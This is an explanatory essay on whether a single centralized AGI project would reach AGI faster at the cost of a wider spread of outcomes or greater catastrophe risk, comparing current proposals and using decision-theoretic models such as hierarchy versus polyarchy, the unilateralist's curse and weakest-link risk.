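# Do Centralized AI Development Regimes Trade Higher Outcome Variance for Speed?

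## What a centralized AI project would be, and what is being asked

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people. As of late 2026, several companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are competing to build one, each with its own staff, investors and safety rules. Some researchers and officials propose replacing this competition with a single project, in which one national or international body does all frontier AI development in its territory or bloc. They most often compare this to the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the atomic bomb.

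Advocates of a single project usually argue that it could pool the chips and researchers now divided among rival companies, guard them better against foreign spies, and slow down at the dangerous stage without a domestic competitor overtaking it. Critics usually object that everything would then depend on whoever ran it. Autocracies have produced both the best and the worst records of economic growth, though economists still dispute the role of good and bad rulers. A centralized AI project might carry a similar risk, since it could be quick and well directed under good leaders but disastrous under bad ones.

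### Speed, spread and tail

That suspicion combines three claims. The speed claim is that a single project would reach AGI sooner than competing projects. The spread claim is that its possible outcomes would vary more, from very good to very bad. The tail claim is that a catastrophe, such as losing control of the AI or a dictator seizing it, would be more likely.

Any of these can be true while the others are false. Procurement rules and security clearances could make a merged project slow, and it could still end in catastrophe, in which case there would be no tradeoff. A merged project could also widen the range of outcomes only on the good side, by making a great success more likely without changing the chance of disaster. Asking whether centralization "trades" variance for speed assumes that centralization makes development faster, which needs its own evidence.

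The growth literature uses several measures of risk, and in practice the same group of countries can score high on one and low on another. Cross-section variance is how widely long-run results differ between units, such as one autocracy and another. Volatility is how much results swing from year to year within one unit. If one country grows by exactly 1 per cent a year for thirty years and its neighbour by exactly 7 per cent, neither is volatile, but the slow country ends about a third richer than it began and the fast one more than seven times as rich. Two countries that both alternate between 0 and 8 per cent are volatile, but their long-run growth is the same.

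Tail risk is the probability of an extreme outcome, here usually a catastrophic one, and variance is a poor guide to it. Take two gambles whose payoffs are growth rates:

| | Possible outcomes | Mean | Variance | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble A | 8 or 2, with equal chances | 5 | 9 | 2 |
| Gamble B | 6 with probability 0.9, −4 with probability 0.1 | 5 | 9 | −4 |

Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. Both outcomes of A are 3 away from the mean, so its variance is 9. B's variance is 0.9 × 1² + 0.1 × 9², which is also 9. The two gambles therefore have the same mean and variance, though B shrinks the economy one time in ten and A never does. Variance and worst case can even rank the gambles in opposite orders. If B's outcomes were a third closer to the mean, its variance would be 4, less than half of A's, but its worst case would be −1, still well below A's. A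 finding about whether centralized regimes have more varied results would therefore neither establish nor refute the tail claim.

Economists can measure cross-section variance among autocracies because there have been many of them. There will be only one centralized AI project, or a few, so its "variance" can only mean how widely its possible outcomes range as judged beforehand. An erratic project is not necessarily dangerous, since it could cancel training runs and replace its director every year and still end well.

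### The designs on offer

The best-known version is a forecast by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. In "IV. The Project", a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), he predicted that the US government would be running some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. In his account, a frightening demonstration of AI, or the discovery of Chinese spies inside the laboratories, changes opinion in Washington. The leading laboratories then merge more or less voluntarily, Congress appropriates trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred core researchers move to a secure site. Aschenbrenner calls the prediction descriptive, but he also defends the result as the least bad option, mainly because he thinks no start-up could protect its models from a determined foreign state.

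The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on what trade with China means for national security, took up the idea soon afterwards. It delivered its full report, summarized in the *2024 Executive Summary* (2024), on 19 November 2024. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, its top recommendation was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, which the Commission defined as systems that would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task". A journalist in The Obsolete Newsletter objected the same day that the call for a race rested on "threadbare evidence". When Axios (2025) asked what the project would entail, commissioner Michael Kuiken said that it would have to work through contracts with AI companies and that the Commission had left the design to the executive branch.

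The most detailed design is for an international project. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, set it out in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), with a draft treaty. The design is modelled on Intelsat, the intergovernmental consortium that built the first global network of communications satellites. Nine countries would found "Intelsat for AGI": the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to the chip industry. Members would agree not to train any model with more than a set amount of computation (initially 10²⁷ arithmetic operations) without the project's approval. Forethought only tentatively believes that such a project is desirable, and expects many of the specifics to be wrong.

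Other proposals for an international project are modeled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. CERN's member states pay for machines that none of them would build alone. Each state has one vote in the governing council, and the founding convention rules out military work and requires publication of results. People who call for a "CERN for AI" often mean different things. Some want a public laboratory that works alongside the companies, perhaps only on safety, which would leave the number of frontier developers the same or raise it by one. Others want a single project, in which the shared laboratory would be the only place where anyone may train the most powerful models.

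A narrower scheme, discussed online among AI safety researchers, would centralize pre-training, the first stage of making a language model and the one that uses the most computation. During this stage, the model learns from enormous quantities of text and other data. A single project would do all pre-training, test for catastrophic risks, and do any further training those two jobs required. More than five private companies would then adapt the resulting models, build products on them and sell access. The project itself could not do any of these things, nor could it lobby politicians or charge monopoly prices.

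| Proposal | Owner | Who could stop it | Research routes | Who could use the models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner's "Project" | Joint venture of companies and the US government | The US chain of command; Congress, through money | One merged effort | The state first, companies later |
| US-China Commission | Not settled; companies under contract | Not settled | As many as there are contracts | Not settled |
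| Forethought's "Intelsat for AGI" | Member states and investors, 52 per cent American | Founding governments | One or more contracted companies | Members; well-behaved outsiders, with restrictions |
| CERN-style laboratory | Member states | A council of members | Several teams on shared machines, if it followed CERN | Anyone, if it followed CERN |
| Pre-training project | Not settled | Outside monitors, in some form | One for pre-training, many after it | Customers of the competing companies |

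These plans involve less state ownership than the Manhattan Project label suggests. Aschenbrenner expects something like the Defense Department's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. He points out that this would be unusually private for such a powerful weapon, since the firms that make parts for nuclear weapons are not allowed to possess a finished one. Kuiken told Axios that the Manhattan and Apollo programmes were themselves contracts with industry. Forethought proposes hiring one or more companies and names Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as candidates.

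The legal route might not involve a purchase either. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) notes in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that the Defense Production Act lets the US executive compel companies to accept national defence contracts and lets the president control the distribution of essential materials and facilities. A government that used those powers to take up the computing capacity needed for frontier training would in effect ban such training everywhere else, without taking the shareholders' shares. Whether a president could do this without Congress or the courts is contested.

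The designs differ much more in who could stop the project. That power also matters more here than it does at a company. If Anthropic halts a training run, OpenAI can carry on, but if a bloc's only project halts, so does frontier development in that bloc.

Aschenbrenner relies on the ordinary constitutional order to constrain the project: courts, laws, generals who refuse illegal orders, and Senate confirmation for the project's leading officials. He wants to avoid the secrecy of the Manhattan Project, which was kept from Congress and the vice president. The alternative, he argues, is to bet on private chief executives "wielding military power and becoming benevolent dictators". Critics of a single project fear that it gambles on the character of one ruler, but Aschenbrenner thinks private development already does. They disagree about where the constraints are stronger, and the answer presumably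 depends on how well the constitutional checks would work on a secret programme in an emergency.

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether centralization is wise, but doubts that ordinary government oversight would be enough and proposes dedicated safeguards. Congress would give a board of technical experts the legal power to block the training of a new model. At fixed checkpoints, staff would have to present a safety case, an evidence-based argument that the next step is acceptable, before continuing. Technicians and leaders could each call an emergency pause. The project would have to resolve safety complaints raised through a dissent channel, not just record them, and a representative would speak for the complainant, who could stay anonymous.

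In Forethought's plan, the checks on the project are international. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the votes, the other eight founders 15 per cent between them, and all countries in good standing 10 per cent; the remaining 23 per cent would be for sale. Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major ones, such as deploying a model or fixing the values it is trained to follow, need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine. The United States could block any major decision. The nine founders together would have 67 per cent of the votes, just over the two-thirds required.

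However, companies may buy shares but not vote them. If companies bought all the shares on sale, and only shares with a vote counted, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes, just over two-thirds, and the tally of founding governments would be the only formal check left. That tally appears in Forethought's summary of the plan but not in the voting clause of its draft treaty.

Forethought seems to expect that votes might fail, because it adds physical safeguards against the United States taking over the project once AGI exists. Half of the computing capacity would sit outside American territory. The leaders of every founding member would have access to kill switches for the data centres. If technically feasible, the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, would be split into encrypted pieces among the founders, and six of the nine would have to agree to decrypt them.

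The designers have said least about research routes, meaning distinct technical approaches to building AGI or making it safe, where one could succeed if another fails. Aschenbrenner proposes bundling the West's best scientists and every available chip into one effort, but doesn't discuss keeping rival approaches alive inside it. Hastings-Woodhouse does, though only for safety research. Each research agenda would have its own team, because nobody yet knows which will yield results, and teams could merge if one direction began to look clearly better. CERN offers a stronger precedent. Its largest accelerator feeds two big general-purpose detectors. Separate collaborations designed these differently and run them independently, so that each can check the other's discoveries. One laboratory can evidently house more than one route, provided somebody funds the duplication.

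Aschenbrenner expects the state to keep the military applications and companies to develop civilian ones once the danger has passed, much as Boeing used what it had learned from bombers to build the 707 airliner. Under Forethought's treaty, non-member countries that refrained from frontier training would get cheap but restricted access to the models, a share of the profits and a promise that nobody would use AI to violate their sovereignty. Those that did not would lose all AI-related trade. The pre-training scheme goes furthest in keeping the builder from also using the models, but the project would still have the most capable ones, including agents trained to do AI research, before anyone else. Its proposer concedes that more work is needed to see whether these limits on the builder would hold.

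The designers also want speed for different reasons. For the Commission, speed is the goal. Forethought would pay for training runs three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen, and admits that this would bring AGI sooner. But it wants the lead so that the project can pause for months at a time when the work becomes dangerous. A single project could therefore be faster for most of the way and slower at the end, and measuring only when AGI arrives would miss the reason for building the project.

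### What exists at the end of 2026

Nobody has built any of this. Two American initiatives have names that suggest otherwise.

President Trump began the Genesis Mission with an executive order of 24 November 2025, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025). The order calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project" and centralizes federal research infrastructure. It directs the Department of Energy to put government datasets, the national laboratories' supercomputers and automated laboratory equipment on one secure platform, where scientists can train models for particular fields and have AI agents test hypotheses. The order does not limit what private companies may train.

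The Genesis Mission aims to double scientific productivity within a decade, as Zhang (2026) reported in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*. Its work is quite dispersed. *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026), from the Department of Energy, gives first-year figures of 297 research projects at 369 institutions, 20 participating federal agencies, and $2.5 billion in AI tools and computing from outside partners. The mission is not concentrating the development of AGI, though it may be concentrating money, since its head, Darío Gil, has had to answer reports that his office diverts other research funds to it.

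Trump, who has been trying to rename AI "super intelligence", announced the "Super Intelligence Force" on 4 October 2026. It is a task force to coordinate the federal effort, according to the Associated Press report in Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Clayton leads it with officials from the Pentagon, the Federal Trade Commission and the government's personnel office, and it answers to the president and the White House chief of staff. It has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*).

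The Super Intelligence Force's first official meeting, on 15 October, began a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle AI. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the members commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers and discussed no new laws or rules. They are also setting up a system for companies to warn the government early of breaches, hacks and similar problems, and they told the companies that delayed notification "will not be tolerated". The warning relies on a voluntary accord that AI chief executives signed in September and that Trump has called "morally binding". If the reporting system works, the government will know more about what happens inside the laboratories, but the companies will still decide whether to train and release models.

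International cooperation has gone no further. In October, the United States and 16 other countries endorsed the Kyoto Vision, which commits them to widening researchers' access to AI tools, data and computing (IANS, *US, 16 nations back 'super intelligence' push*, 2026) but does not include a joint AGI project.

Public ownership, on the other hand, is now disputed. Senator Bernie Sanders has argued that the government should own half of each large AI company, and in the first half of 2026 some senior Trump administration officials held preliminary talks with companies about equity stakes or profit-sharing. Adam Thierer responded to both in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in June by the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets. Thierer distinguishes "hard" nationalization, or outright ownership, from "soft"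 nationalization through equity stakes and partnerships, and rejects both. He argues that markets find out what works by letting firms try different things, most of which turn out to be wrong. If the state becomes a co-owner, he argues, officials will have to decide which firms deserve support and which technical solutions get built. In his view, taxes and general regulation could address the same concerns with fewer drawbacks.

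The journalist Spencer Ackerman wants the government to take ownership of AI companies without compensation. *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (Ackerman, 2026) republishes and defends a column that appeared in the magazine *Zeteo* at the end of October. Some readers had taken the column for a bailout plan, with France's well-compensated nationalizations of the 1980s in mind. Ackerman argues on grounds of sovereignty that a handful of owners control what their own researchers describe as a possible cause of human extinction, that the public cannot see into the laboratories to judge whether this is true or a sales pitch, and that no private person should hold such power in either case. Ackerman would use the Defense Production Act to take the companies. As Hastings-Woodhouse describes it, that Act gives the government contracts and priority over supplies, which falls short of ownership, and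 the Fifth Amendment requires just compensation when the state takes private property.

Thierer and Ackerman are arguing about different things. Thierer's case is strongest against merging the laboratories and much weaker against a passive half-share in each, which need not end any line of research. Ackerman argues that the wrong people have control, but the powers of the Defense Production Act belong to the president, so the seizure would move control from several executives to the president alone. Neither says how many separate laboratories there should be afterwards.

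### Four meanings of "centralized"

Much of the confusion goes away once "centralized" is split into four things that can vary independently.

Centralization can mean having fewer independent developers at the frontier, or at the extreme, only one. A merger between two private frontier developers would centralize AI in this sense, even with no government involved.

**State ownership** means that a government owns the developers, wholly or in part. Sanders's plan would apply this to every large company without changing the number of companies.

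**Fewer people or bodies can block a training run, a release or a dangerous use.** Forethought's project would be the only one in its bloc, but it would still need six governments to agree before it deployed a model. A private company whose founder controls the board may need only one person's agreement.

**Developers pursue fewer distinct technical approaches.** This can happen even among competitors if they all copy whatever worked last, and a single project can avoid it by paying for parallel teams.

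Aschenbrenner's "Project" would centralize AI in the first sense, probably in the fourth, and only partly in the second. Whether it would in the third sense depends on how well constitutional checks still worked under secrecy. Evidence about one sense may not apply to another. The finding that growth varies more among autocracies than among democracies is about the people who can veto a ruler, and an autocracy may still have thousands of competing firms. Thierer's point about discovery is about research routes, and would apply equally to a private monopoly.

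## Models of error when one body decides and when many do

The harm done by a mistaken decision about a project depends partly on who else has to agree before anyone acts on it. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) compares two ways of arranging fallible evaluators. In a hierarchy, one evaluator passes promising proposals up to another, and a proposal goes ahead only if both approve. In a "polyarchy", either evaluator can approve a proposal alone, so a proposal that one turns down gets a second chance with the other.

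### Second hurdles and second chances

Suppose two evaluators each approve a given proposal with probability p, independently of each other. A hierarchy accepts the proposal only if both approve, which happens with probability p². A polyarchy rejects it only if both turn it down, which happens with probability (1−p)², so it accepts with probability 1−(1−p)². If p is one half, the hierarchy accepts a quarter of proposals and the polyarchy three quarters.

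Evaluators with any skill have a higher p for good proposals than for bad ones. Let it be 0.8 for good proposals and 0.3 for bad ones:

| | Good proposals wrongly rejected | Bad proposals wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|
| One evaluator alone | 20% | 30% |
| Hierarchy of two | 36% | 9% |
| Polyarchy of two | 4% | 51% |

The hierarchy accepts fewer bad projects than the polyarchy but rejects more good ones, although neither arrangement improves anyone's judgement. The first large-sample test of the model, published in 2012, found the same pattern in real committees. Those that required more agreement accepted fewer bad projects, missed more good ones and approved fewer projects overall.

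The two arrangements give different results only when the evaluators disagree, which happens with probability 2p(1−p). The polyarchy therefore does better if the disputed proposals are worth pursuing on balance. In the table, the evaluators disagree about 32 per cent of the good proposals and 42 per cent of the bad ones. If good and bad proposals are equally common, and a good one gains as much as a bad one loses, the disputed proposals lose more than they gain, so the hierarchy does better. Stricter evaluators who approve 60 per cent of good proposals and 10 per cent of bad ones would disagree about 48 per cent of the good and 18 per cent of the bad, so the polyarchy would do better.

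The best structure depends on the stakes as well as the error rates. If a bad proposal costs ten times what a good one earns, even the hierarchy in the table loses money on average, and rejecting everything would be better. Adding a third evaluator to the chain makes it profitable again, because all three approve 51 per cent of the good proposals but under 3 per cent of the bad. This is the simplest argument for requiring several approvals before a dangerous training run.

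Evaluators can also adapt their standards to the arrangement they work in. Sah (1991) explains in *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems* that an evaluator in a polyarchy has reason to be stricter, because nobody else will check the decision and because another evaluator has already rejected some of the proposals. In the cases economists had worked out by then, once all evaluators had adjusted their standards, the polyarchy earned more if their information was very noisy.

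Sah also suspects that long chains are bad for unfamiliar ideas, because even experts struggle to explain such ideas to each other and rely on their biases instead. When photocopying became feasible, almost every large office-equipment company, with the exception of Xerox, failed to see a market for it. Two economics journals rejected Fischer Black and Myron Scholes's paper on pricing options before one of them reversed its decision, and the paper later became a foundation of modern finance. If there had been only one office-equipment company or one journal, these ideas might have been delayed much longer.

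Competing AI companies form a polyarchy, since any of them can train a model that the others think too dangerous. A single project is a hierarchy only if someone besides its director can refuse approval, as the technical board that Hastings-Woodhouse proposes could. If the director decides alone, the project belongs in the top row of the table. A project could also use different rules for different decisions, letting any team start an odd line of research while requiring several approvals before a large training run.

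Most real bodies fall between the extremes and require k approvals from n members. Sah's rule is to set k at the smallest number of yes votes that makes a proposal worth accepting, given the evidence from all n votes. If nine reviewers each judge a model correctly nine times in ten, and half of all models are safe, each yes vote multiplies the odds that the model is safe by nine and each no vote divides them by nine. A five-to-four vote in favor gives odds of 9 to 1, and a six-to-three vote gives 729 to 1. Requiring six of nine approvals is therefore the best rule if a dangerous model would do between 9 and 729 times as much harm as a safe one would do good.

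The nine in "six of nine" matches the number of founding governments in Forethought's plan. If the harm were a million times the benefit, the best rule would be eight of nine. This arithmetic assumes that the nine governments err independently, but allied governments reading the same intelligence briefing probably would not.

### One ruler or many

Sah applies the same idea to whole societies. He divides authority over policy among "preceptors", his word for political leaders, planners and senior officials, and calls a society more centralized if it has fewer of them. All preceptors are fallible, but some are more fallible than others, and nobody can fully tell in advance which ones. Their combined performance in each period determines how much capital the society has at the start of the next.

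He compares this to splitting a fortune equally among investment managers drawn at random from one pool. The expected return is the same with one manager or ten, but with ten, each manager's incompetence or brilliance affects only a tenth of the fortune. More centralized societies should therefore have the same average performance but more volatile results, with the largest difference in volatility between an absolute dictatorship and a country that distributes authority broadly. A centralized society may get Lee Kuan Yew of Singapore or Park Chung Hee of South Korea, Sah writes, but it may also get Idi Amin of Uganda.

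"Volatile" here refers to variance across countries, as in the contrast between Singapore and Uganda, and also to swings within one country. Sah uses the argument to explain why the Soviet economy did remarkably well in some periods but poorly overall. Easterly (2011) recounts in *Benevolent Autocrats* that economists later cited the passage when they attributed the wide spread of growth among autocracies to good and bad rulers, an explanation Easterly doubts. Sah's model contains no growth data, so it can establish that fallible rulers would produce such a spread but not that they did.

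The model assumes equal averages, but Sah does not claim they are equal in reality. Centralization might raise the average through coordination and economies of scale. Lenin hoped to turn all of society into "a single office and a single factory", and Soviet planners defended collective farms partly by arguing that one authority could allocate tractors better. Sah replies that coordination depends on communication, which is also fallible, and delays decisions that have to wait for others. These delays do the most harm when circumstances change quickly.

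Centralization might also raise the average through better selection, since a society that depends on a few people has more reason to choose them carefully. Imperial China examined candidates for its tiny governing class for about two thousand years, and emperors sometimes supervised in person. In Sah's view, such systems decay as candidates learn to pass by coaching. They also keep selecting for qualities that were useful when the test was designed. A larger group of decision makers is more likely to include someone with the qualities that turn out to matter. Whoever appointed the head of a single AI project would have strong reason to choose well, but would have to choose before knowing what the hardest decisions would be.

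Sah's most relevant point for AI is that a wider spread of outcomes also lowers the average if an economy collapses once its capital falls below some level. This might happen when a country loses its credit rating, investors abandon projects and its industry decays. A very bad ruler then does more harm than a very good one does good, because successors inherit the collapsed economy. An AI catastrophe that killed everyone or permanently ended human control would be the extreme case, because no later leader could make up the loss.

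### Where the extra variance comes from

A companion paper, *The Quality of Managers in Centralized Versus Decentralized Organizations* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1991), explains the extra variance. In its model, managers choose their successors, and good managers choose better than bad ones. In a decentralized economy with two managers, each picks one successor, whereas in a centralized economy a single boss picks both.

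Say a good manager picks a good successor with probability 0.8 and a bad manager does so with probability 0.4. In the long run, two thirds of managers are good in either economy. But the combinations differ:

| | Both managers good | One of each | Both managers bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each picks one successor | 44.4% | 44.4% | 11.1% |
| One boss picks both | 48.0% | 37.3% | 14.7% |

The boss is on average as good as the managers in the other economy, but a bad boss tends to get both appointments wrong. The two appointments are therefore positively correlated, and in this model the correlation equals the square of the gap in hiring skill between good and bad managers, (0.8 − 0.4)², or 0.16. If good and bad managers were equally good at hiring, the correlation would be zero and centralization would not affect the spread.

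The same mechanism limits how much safety any group can get from numbers. Take n decisions whose results each have variance σ², with a correlation of ρ between any two. To find the variance of their average, add up the n variances and the covariances between all n(n−1) ordered pairs, each equal to ρσ², and divide by n²:

Variance of the average = [nσ² + n(n−1)ρσ²] / n² = σ²[1 + (n−1)ρ] / n

If ρ is 0, the variance of the average decision is σ²/n, so the average of ten decisions has a tenth of the variance of one. If ρ is 1, the variance is σ² however many decisions there are. If ρ is between 0 and 1, the variance falls towards ρσ² as n grows, but never below it.

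| Correlation | n = 1 | n = 3 | n = 10 | No limit on n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | σ² | 0.33σ² | 0.10σ² | 0 |
| 0.5 | σ² | 0.67σ² | 0.55σ² | 0.50σ² |
| 0.9 | σ² | 0.93σ² | 0.91σ² | 0.90σ² |

Decisions with a correlation of 0.5 spread risk no better than two independent decisions would, however many there are. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare shows how badly an investor who overlooks correlation can misjudge risk. Ten property investments in different American states have a combined expected profit of 10 and, if independent, a standard deviation of about 4.1, so the investor loses money only if profit falls almost two and a half standard deviations below that expectation. If the state markets have a correlation of 0.9, the standard deviation rises to about 12.4. Assuming normally distributed returns, the chance of a loss rises from under 1 per cent to about 21 per cent, although each investment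 is as risky as before.

AI companies that train similar models on similar data, using methods they learned from each other, might together count as little more than one independent attempt, although whether their failures are correlated is an empirical question. Failures can also be negatively correlated. A funder who deliberately backed approaches that succeed in opposite circumstances would reduce the spread of outcomes more than the same number of independent approaches would, and a single project could do this more easily than rivals who all want to copy the leader.

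### When outcomes do not average

The analysis since the investment manager example depends on the assumption that good results offset bad ones. That is reasonable for investment returns, but it may be wrong for a technology when one developer's work could kill people who had nothing to do with it.

Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, distinguished three ways in which contributions can combine into a shared result. Economists had usually assumed summation, in which the contributions add up; dividing the total by the number of contributors gives the average. Under a weakest-link rule, the smallest contribution determines the result, as when each person is responsible for one link of a chain. Under a best-shot rule, the largest contribution determines it, as when anybody might win a single, overwhelmingly important prize.

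Suppose that each AGI project independently has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe for everyone. With three projects, the chance that at least one causes it is 1 − 0.9³, or 27.1 per cent, nearly three times the risk from one project. The risk rises because the outcome follows a weakest-link rule, in which one project's failure is enough to harm everyone. If the outcome depended on the average of the projects' errors instead, three projects would be safer than one.

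Now suppose the single project has three independent reviewers, each with a 10 per cent chance of passing a fatal flaw, and that catastrophe requires at least two of them to err. The chance that exactly two err is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9, or 2.7 per cent, and the chance that all three do is 0.1 per cent, for a total of 2.8 per cent.

It would be unfair to compare this only with three projects that have no reviewers. If each of the three had the same panel, the chance that at least one failed would be 1 − 0.972³, or 8.2 per cent:

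| | No review panel | Two of three reviewers must err |
|---|---|---|
| One project | 10% | 2.8% |
| Three independent projects | 27.1% | 8.2% |

With these numbers, adding the panel reduces the risk slightly more than merging the projects does, and doing both reduces it most. Merging the three projects and abolishing outside review would raise the risk from 8.2 to 10 per cent.

Correlated errors lower the risk of catastrophe when there are rival projects, but raise it when several reviewers oversee a single project. Suppose that half the time the three rival projects succeed or fail together because they rely on the same method, and that otherwise they are independent. The chance of at least one catastrophe falls from 27.1 to 18.6 per cent, because their failures tend to coincide. The same correlation among the single project's reviewers raises its risk from 2.8 to 6.4 per cent, because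 they more often make the same mistake. If errors are perfectly correlated, both figures become 10 per cent.

The same is true of Sah and Stiglitz's managers. If an economy works only when both managers are good, a centralized economy works 48.0 per cent of the time and a decentralized one 44.4 per cent. If one good manager is enough, the centralized economy works 85.3 per cent of the time and the decentralized one 88.9 per cent. More generally, Sah and Stiglitz say that centralization raises expected output if each extra good manager adds more than the last, and lowers it if each adds less.

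Some of what AI projects produce fits the best-shot rule. For example, a reliable method for making AI systems do what people intend would only need to be discovered once. If each project has a 40 per cent chance of finding it, the chance that at least one of three independent projects does is 78.4 per cent. The best-shot rule could therefore apply to the same three laboratories' safety research even if the weakest-link rule applies to their accidents.

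These effects can come close to cancelling out. If each project has the 40 per cent chance of discovery and the 10 per cent risk without it, and the method completely removes the risk for any project that uses it in time, a single project has a 6.0 per cent chance of catastrophe. The chance is 5.9 per cent with three projects that share any discovery at once, and 16.9 per cent with three that keep their discoveries to themselves. The numbers are invented, but in this example the case for having several projects depends almost entirely on whether a company would share its most valuable safety technique with its competitors.

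### Acting on the most optimistic estimate

The weakest-link argument does not require anyone to be selfish or careless. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a group of people who all want the common good, any of whom could alone take an action that affects everybody. Each person estimates the action's value with a random error and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. If the true value is negative, whether the action is taken depends on the person who overestimates it most.

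In 1859 Thomas Austin, a landowner in Australia, imported a dozen or two wild rabbits, reportedly thinking that a few could do little harm. Many others could have done so earlier but had not. One person's more optimistic judgment was enough for rabbits to overrun much of the country's farmland.

The mathematics is the same as for a polyarchy. If each person has probability p of wrongly judging the action beneficial, the chance that at least one of N people takes it is 1−(1−p)^N. When the action's true value is below zero by one standard deviation of the error in judgment, a single person wrongly takes it about 16 per cent of the time, and the chance that at least one of four people does is about 50 per cent.

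People who understand the problem can compensate by demanding more evidence before acting. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how much more when the action's true value and the errors in estimating it both follow a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). Someone who shares the power to act with one other person should act only if the estimated value is above 0.54, and someone who shares it with three others only if it is above 1. They do not need to communicate, but each has to know roughly how many others there are and trust them to be equally cautious. An AI company that followed the rule while its rivals ignored it would hold itself back without stopping them.

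A majority vote works better, and in the model it comes close to what people who knew the true value would achieve. Letting the tallest person decide also works better, even though height has nothing to do with judgement, because only one person's error counts and the most optimistic member of the group no longer gets their way automatically. A single AI project could therefore reduce the risk of a reckless launch even if its director were no wiser than the chief executives who would otherwise decide. However, the rule offers no protection if the person deciding is biased, as a director who badly wanted to launch would be.

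The curse also works in reverse when any one member of a group can stop something. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the United Nations Security Council, where each of five permanent members can veto a resolution that the rest support. The kill switches in Forethought's plan could have the same effect. If any one of the nine leaders could shut the project down alone, and each had an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly doing so at some point, the chance of at least one mistaken shutdown would be 61 per cent. That risk may be acceptable, since people can usually reverse a shutdown but cannot reverse an extinction. Mistaken shutdowns would still reduce the speed that supporters want from the project.

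Bostrom and colleagues concede that many advances came from dissidents who acted against the opinion of nearly everyone around them, and that most of Daniel Ellsberg's peers with access to the Pentagon Papers would presumably have voted against leaking them. *The Unilateralist's Curse* replies that people may remember the mavericks who were right better than those who were wrong, and that past societies may have been so deferential that a bias towards acting alone did them good. A critical essay, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, treats the concession as a serious weakness. But a good average record for mavericks would not settle the matter for AGI, because none of their failures could have prevented all later attempts, as a failure with AGI might.

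### Draws from an urn

A debate about Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* directly raised the question of whether AI development follows the weakest-link or the best-shot rule. The post had tentatively opposed centralization because of the risk of concentrating power. One reader compared building an AGI to drawing a ball from an urn, an image Bostrom had used for inventions in general. The urn contains aligned AIs, which do what people intend, and misaligned ones, which do not. More projects mean more draws. The reader argued that a misaligned AI would do more harm than an aligned one could prevent, because killing or coercing people is easier than protecting them. The right policy, on this view, would be to draw as seldom as possible, inspect each ball carefully, and use any aligned AI to improve the contents of the urn before drawing again.

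The urn argument differs from the unilateralist's curse, which comes from people holding different beliefs about the same action. In the urn argument, everyone could agree that each draw carries a 5 per cent risk, and the danger would come from the world taking that risk repeatedly. Three such draws carry a combined risk of 14.3 per cent.

In this argument, risk depends on the number of draws, and a single project draws again whenever it trains a substantially new system. If it trained three generations of AGI with an independent 10 per cent risk each time, its cumulative risk would be 27.1 per cent, the same as for three rivals that trained one each. Centralization helps only to the extent that the project makes fewer draws or learns enough between them to make the next one safer.

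The draws may not be independent either. Alignment may be easy, so that nearly every ball is good, or current methods may always fail, and nobody yet knows which. In the extreme case, there is a 10 per cent chance that every ball is bad and a 90 per cent chance that none is. The chance of drawing a bad ball is then 10 per cent with either one draw or three, so the number of projects doesn't affect this risk.

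One of the post's writers replied that a single responsible laboratory might make the others safer. It could find an alignment method and share it, or produce experimental evidence of danger so convincing that regulators and rivals changed course. The writer preferred five projects, two of which had solved alignment, to one project with a two-in-five chance of solving it. The first reader doubted that companies would share such valuable secrets, and suspected that a government able to make all of them act on the evidence would amount to centralization anyway.

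They came closest to agreeing about timing. The writer expected good apples to matter more at the capability levels of the time and for a few years after, but accepted that this could easily reverse once AI systems could design world-ending weapons. If that is right, having several projects would be an advantage early on and a danger later, and the important decision would be when to merge them. Another commenter questioned whether every bad draw is equally bad. A misaligned AI might do more damage if it were the only powerful AI than if it were surrounded by aligned ones. If so, the single project would have fewer but worse catastrophes.

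### When the number of projects changes each one's risk

The most questionable assumption in the comparison between 10 and 27.1 per cent is that each project's risk stays the same whether there is one project or three. Competition may lead developers to cut corners or to try to be seen as the safest, and a merged project may be more careful without rivals or more complacent without critics. For three independent projects to be as safe together as one with a 10 per cent risk, each would need a risk of about 3.5 per cent, because 0.965³ is about 0.9. If splitting the project doubled each part's risk to 20 per cent, the total would be 48.8 per cent. Merging three projects that each had a 10 per cent risk would be more dangerous overall if the merged project's risk exceeded 27.1 per cent.

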